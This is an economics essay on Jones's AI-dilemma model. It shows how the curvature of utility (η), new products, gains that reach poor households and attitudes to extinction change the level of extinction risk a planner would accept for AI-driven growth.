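| η | Infinite consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 41% | 21% | 43% |
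| 1.61 | 13% | 8.5% | 32% |
| 2.05 | 7% | 4.6% | 29% |

Even if we fully accept the pooled estimate, the cutoff for infinite consumption could be from 7% to 41%. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff for 10% growth ranges from 29% to 43%, so the exact value of η matters less than whether AI lengthens lives.

In an interview with Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones said that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true if η is 2 or more, but at an η of 1.18, infinite consumption justifies twice as much risk as 10% growth does.

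### Averaging over an uncertain η

The cutoff falls steeply as η rises above 1 and then levels off, so underestimating η changes the cutoff more than overestimating it by the same amount. Suppose η is equally likely to be 1.18 or 2.05. The cutoffs for infinite consumption at these values are 41% and 7%, which average 24%, but the cutoff at the average η of about 1.61 is only 13%. Treating the best estimate of η as certain therefore gives a cutoff that is too cautious for someone who is unsure of η.

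A planner who maximizes expected utility would average welfare under the two values of η, which requires putting the two utility curves on a common scale. If a year of life today counts equally under both curves, the planner accepts a risk of up to 28%. If infinite consumption counts equally under both, the cutoff is 24%, the same as the simple average. Evidence on η can't settle which scale is right, because people's choices don't depend on the units used to measure their utility.

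Low values of η matter more as the possible gains grow. In the following table, the planner assigns a 95% probability to η being 2 and a 5% probability to a lower value, and a year of life today is worth the same under both. Under the table's assumptions, AI raises consumption immediately to a level that then stays constant, and there is no growth without AI.

| The other 5% | 50-fold gain | Million-fold gain | Unlimited gain |
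|---|---|---|---|
| also η = 2 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| η = 1 | 16% | 21% | any risk short of certainty |
| η = 0.5 | 20% | 94% | any risk short of certainty |

The 5% makes little difference for a 50-fold gain, but it determines the result if gains are unlimited, because 5% of an infinite utility is still infinite. Even the pooled estimate leaves about a 0.3% chance that the mean η is 1 or less, if its errors follow a normal distribution. With unlimited gains, that chance would be enough to make the planner accept any risk short of certain extinction.

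Physical limits partly solve this problem. Infinite consumption is impossible in a finite universe, and growth at current rates would reach basic physical limits within 100,000 years. If gains are finite, a small probability of log utility has only a moderate effect. But a small probability that η is 0.5 can still dominate the calculation, and several of the estimates from wages and the value of life are near 0.5.

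### Beyond the incomes anyone has measured

η is uncertain at today's incomes, and the models also need its value at incomes nobody has had. According to Jones, GDP per person in the United States has risen about 18-fold since 1870, while log utility in his first model leads to a further 55-fold rise in consumption. Most of the evidence on η comes from much smaller differences in income, such as those between one year and the next for a household, or between two families in the same country.

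The meta-analysis, which was meant to help governments weigh benefits to rich and poor households, illustrates the difficulty. At an η of 1.61, a dollar is worth about five times as much to an American household with an income of $44,250 as to one with $128,000. The researchers find this believable, since the poorer household would struggle to afford an adequate diet. For households with incomes of $5,000 and $500,000, the ratio is about 1,600. The researchers recommend capping the weights so that no dollar counts for more than five times or less than half as much as a dollar to the median household.

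The lower cap is a convenient rule for ordinary regulations, meant to avoid controversy rather than to describe utility. If we treat it as a theory of utility, an extra dollar stops losing value once a household has about 1.5 times the median income. Utility then has no ceiling, so infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, which would reverse the verdict on AI.

η may not be constant. Meyer and Meyer report that researchers disagree about whether relative risk aversion rises, falls or stays the same as people get richer. The next table shows how much this could matter. Each curve has one η up to three times today's consumption, about the gap between the two households above, and may have a different one beyond that. In every case, a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, and the gain is immediate.

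| η up to three times today's consumption | η beyond that | 50-fold gain | Unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 26% |
| 2 | 1 | 21% | any risk short of certainty |
| 2 | 2 | 14% | 14% |

Evidence from ordinary incomes still narrows the estimate of acceptable risk for a 50-fold gain, because the first tripling of consumption provides a large share of the added utility. If gains are unlimited, whether the acceptable risk has any limit depends entirely on the part of the utility curve that nobody can observe.

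### New goods

Even a perfectly measured utility curve would describe only the goods people can buy today. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was very rich but died of an infection in 1836, when no amount of money could buy an antibiotic. If extra money loses value quickly because there is little left to buy, new goods can restore some of that value.

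Trammell builds this into the utility function in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*. People spread their spending evenly over a range of products, and total utility is the sum of the utility from each. The utility from each product is isoelastic with η above 1, so it has a ceiling. If consumption doubles and the range stays the same, people move closer to the ceiling for each product. If the range doubles too, they consume as much of each product as before, so an extra dollar keeps its value and total utility doubles.

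This changes the Ramsey rule to

interest rate = impatience + η × (growth of consumption − growth of the product range)

Suppose η is 4, consumption grows by 2% a year and the product range by 1.5%. The interest rate is then only two percentage points above impatience, and an economist who ignored new products would conclude that η was 1. The formula could explain why estimates of η based on the level of interest rates are much lower than those based on how saving responds to changes in rates. A steady flow of new products lowers the level of rates without affecting how saving responds. Similarly, *New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon, 2019) finds that growth in the number of product groups makes people save more and lowers the safe interest rate.

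New products have a very large effect on the risk cutoff. The next table uses Trammell's utility function with η = 2, v = 6 and an immediate 50-fold rise in consumption, though Trammell does not make this calculation.

| Range of products after AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 14% |
| 10% wider | 22% |
| twice as wide | 57% |
| ten times as wide | 91% |

With twice as many products, a planner with an η of 2 accepts more risk than a planner with log utility and today's products, whose cutoff is 39%. These figures are probably too high. They assume that every new product adds as much to life as an existing one, but many new products replace old ones. Trammell gives the example of a bigger loaf of bread, which offers nothing that two ordinary loaves did not. The figures also assume that nobody would invent the products without AI. If people would have invented them anyway, AI's only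 contribution is to make them available sooner.

Historical data might show how much new goods have raised utility. Trammell and Jones use Trammell's method to infer utility growth in the United States between 1940 and 2024 from the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL grew by 6.0% a year before adjusting for inflation. Adding impatience of 1% and subtracting an interest rate of 4.7% implies that lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. A standard utility curve that stays the same over time implies that it only doubled. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods raised the ceiling on utility.

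However, the estimate is fragile. According to Trammell and Jones, if the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Their main calculation also implies that it has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to believe after four decades of new medicines and electronics. The method shows that the standard curve could be badly wrong, but it doesn't yet give a reliable measure of the error.

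New goods also make it less clear what a 50-fold rise in consumption means. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. People gradually shift their spending to music, so measured growth falls toward 1%, even though they have as much food as before and music as well. Two AI futures with the same measured growth could therefore differ greatly in how good they are. Trammell admits to having no idea how people would value variety against quantity after a thousandfold rise in GDP.

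In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people spend more on reducing catastrophic risk as they get richer because they have little else to spend money on. New products give them other things to buy, which can reduce spending on safety. Trammell points out that people who care mainly about the long-term future might therefore want to slow the introduction of new products for a time, even though such products are the main source of long-run welfare gains in the new-products model.

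### Gains that go to the poor

Jones's model starts everyone at the average American's level of consumption, but most people are much poorer than that. For them, even a large gain could stay within the range of incomes that exist today. We can estimate the value of a rise from $4,000 to $40,000 a year without guessing about unprecedented wealth or future products.

It is hard to decide what the person's present life is worth. One option is to extend the curve fitted to the average American down to $4,000. The tenfold gain then justifies a 38% risk of death at η = 1 and an 84% risk at η = 1.61. The acceptable risk rises because a higher η lowers the value of a life in poverty. On this curve, with η = 1.61, life is no better than death at about $3,200 a year, so a life on $4,000 has hardly any value.

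The other option is to use what poor people themselves would pay for safety. If the value of life rises in proportion to income, as comparisons between countries roughly suggest, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption to this person as well. The gain then justifies a 28% risk at η = 1 and a 17% risk at η = 1.61. These figures are more believable, since poor people do not behave as though their lives were nearly worthless. They also restore the usual pattern, in which a higher η justifies less risk.

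Gains for the poor are therefore a better argument for accepting some risk than extreme wealth for the rich, because that argument doesn't depend on the unobserved part of the utility curve. But it applies only if the gains reach the poor, and there are other ways to raise their incomes that don't put everyone's life at risk.

### Whose attitude counts

The pooled estimate of η mostly measures how much individuals dislike uneven consumption over time. Using it to decide how much extinction risk to accept assumes that it also describes their attitude to risk, and that a planner should adopt it on behalf of everyone.

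The meta-analysis defends a narrower use. It distinguishes two reasons for giving more weight to a poor person's dollar. The first is that the dollar buys more well-being, which the paper treats as a factual matter that analysts can estimate from people's behavior. The second is that society may care more about well-being when it goes to people who have little of it. The paper considers this an ethical judgment for elected decision-makers and excludes it from its weights.

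A planner who made that ethical judgment would be more cautious about AI, even if everyone had log utility. If the planner counts the square root of each person's utility, so that additional well-being matters less for people who already have a lot, the acceptable risk for an immediate 50-fold gain falls from 39% to 22%. Whether to take the square root is a judgment about how to compare people, so it can't be settled by studies of saving or gambling, which measure what people choose for themselves.

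Jones's model leaves out a separate aversion to everyone dying at once, which could matter even more. Someone with this aversion could count extinction as worse than losing the welfare humanity would have had without AI. The next table shows how this aversion changes the cutoff for 10% growth.

| How bad extinction is, compared with Jones's model | Cutoff at η = 1 | Cutoff at η = 1.61 |
|---|---|---|
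| the same | 36% | 8.5% |
| twice as bad | 22% | 4.4% |
| ten times as bad | 5% | 0.9% |

A planner with log utility who considers extinction ten times as bad accepts about the same risk as one with an η of 2 in Jones's original model. The VSL is estimated from risks that kill one person at a time, so it provides no evidence on this multiplier.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), attempts to include such an aversion. It assumes that AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year and compares several ways of relating welfare to population size. The planner accepts a 52% risk of extinction when welfare rises in proportion to population, 36% when it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% when it rises more slowly still.

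The range shows how much population ethics matters, but the figures are not reliable. The logarithmic version sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the people alive today count for nothing and only population growth has value. All the versions also leave the value of extinction at zero, so they make additional people less valuable without making extinction any worse. This is not the view that Jones says his model omits.

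### The charge of circularity

Jones finds what the model implies about infinite consumption unappealing when η is 1 or less, but a critic could object that preferring higher values for this reason is circular. We would then have built caution into the model by choosing those values, so its results would give no independent reason to be cautious about AI.

The objection succeeds against anyone who uses the verdict as the only evidence for η, but not against someone who takes 1.61 from studies of saving and spending, since those researchers were not thinking about extinction. A milder form of the problem affects their work too. Economists often judge an estimate by whether its consequences seem reasonable, which is partly why there is publication bias. The meta-analysis resists this by keeping values above 4 or 5. Dropping them was considered because they imply very high discount rates, but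 any limit would be arbitrary and could bias the mean.

It can also be reasonable to let verdicts about particular cases influence η. If η partly expresses an ethical view about how much additional wealth should count, those verdicts are relevant, as they are for other ethical principles. Unbounded utility is also a problem well outside AI, because a planner who has it will stake everything on a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many people reject it in any context.

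But rejecting fanaticism requires only that utility have a ceiling somewhere, and it can have one even if η is not well above 1 at the incomes economists study. Suppose that utility is logarithmic up to a thousand times today's consumption and that η is 2 beyond that. Utility then has a ceiling, but the planner would still accept a 57% risk of extinction for an immediate jump to unlimited consumption.

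In a post, harsimony argues from investment practice that η is above 1. Investors who maximize log utility take very large positions, which can ruin them if they have misjudged the odds, so many professionals bet less. This is a good reason to distrust estimated probabilities, and so to be cautious about AI, where nobody knows the odds. But it is weak evidence of how fast an extra dollar loses value, because an investor with log utility who knew that the odds might be wrong would also bet less.

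Someone convinced that a one-in-three risk of extinction is unacceptable could conclude either that η is at least 2, or that η is 1 and extinction is much worse than the model assumes. The first conclusion also implies that governments should give much more weight to benefits for poor households and less to benefits for richer future generations, while the second leaves those policies unchanged. Anyone who accepts a high η only because of what it implies about AI should therefore check whether they also accept its implications for taxes, aid and climate policy.
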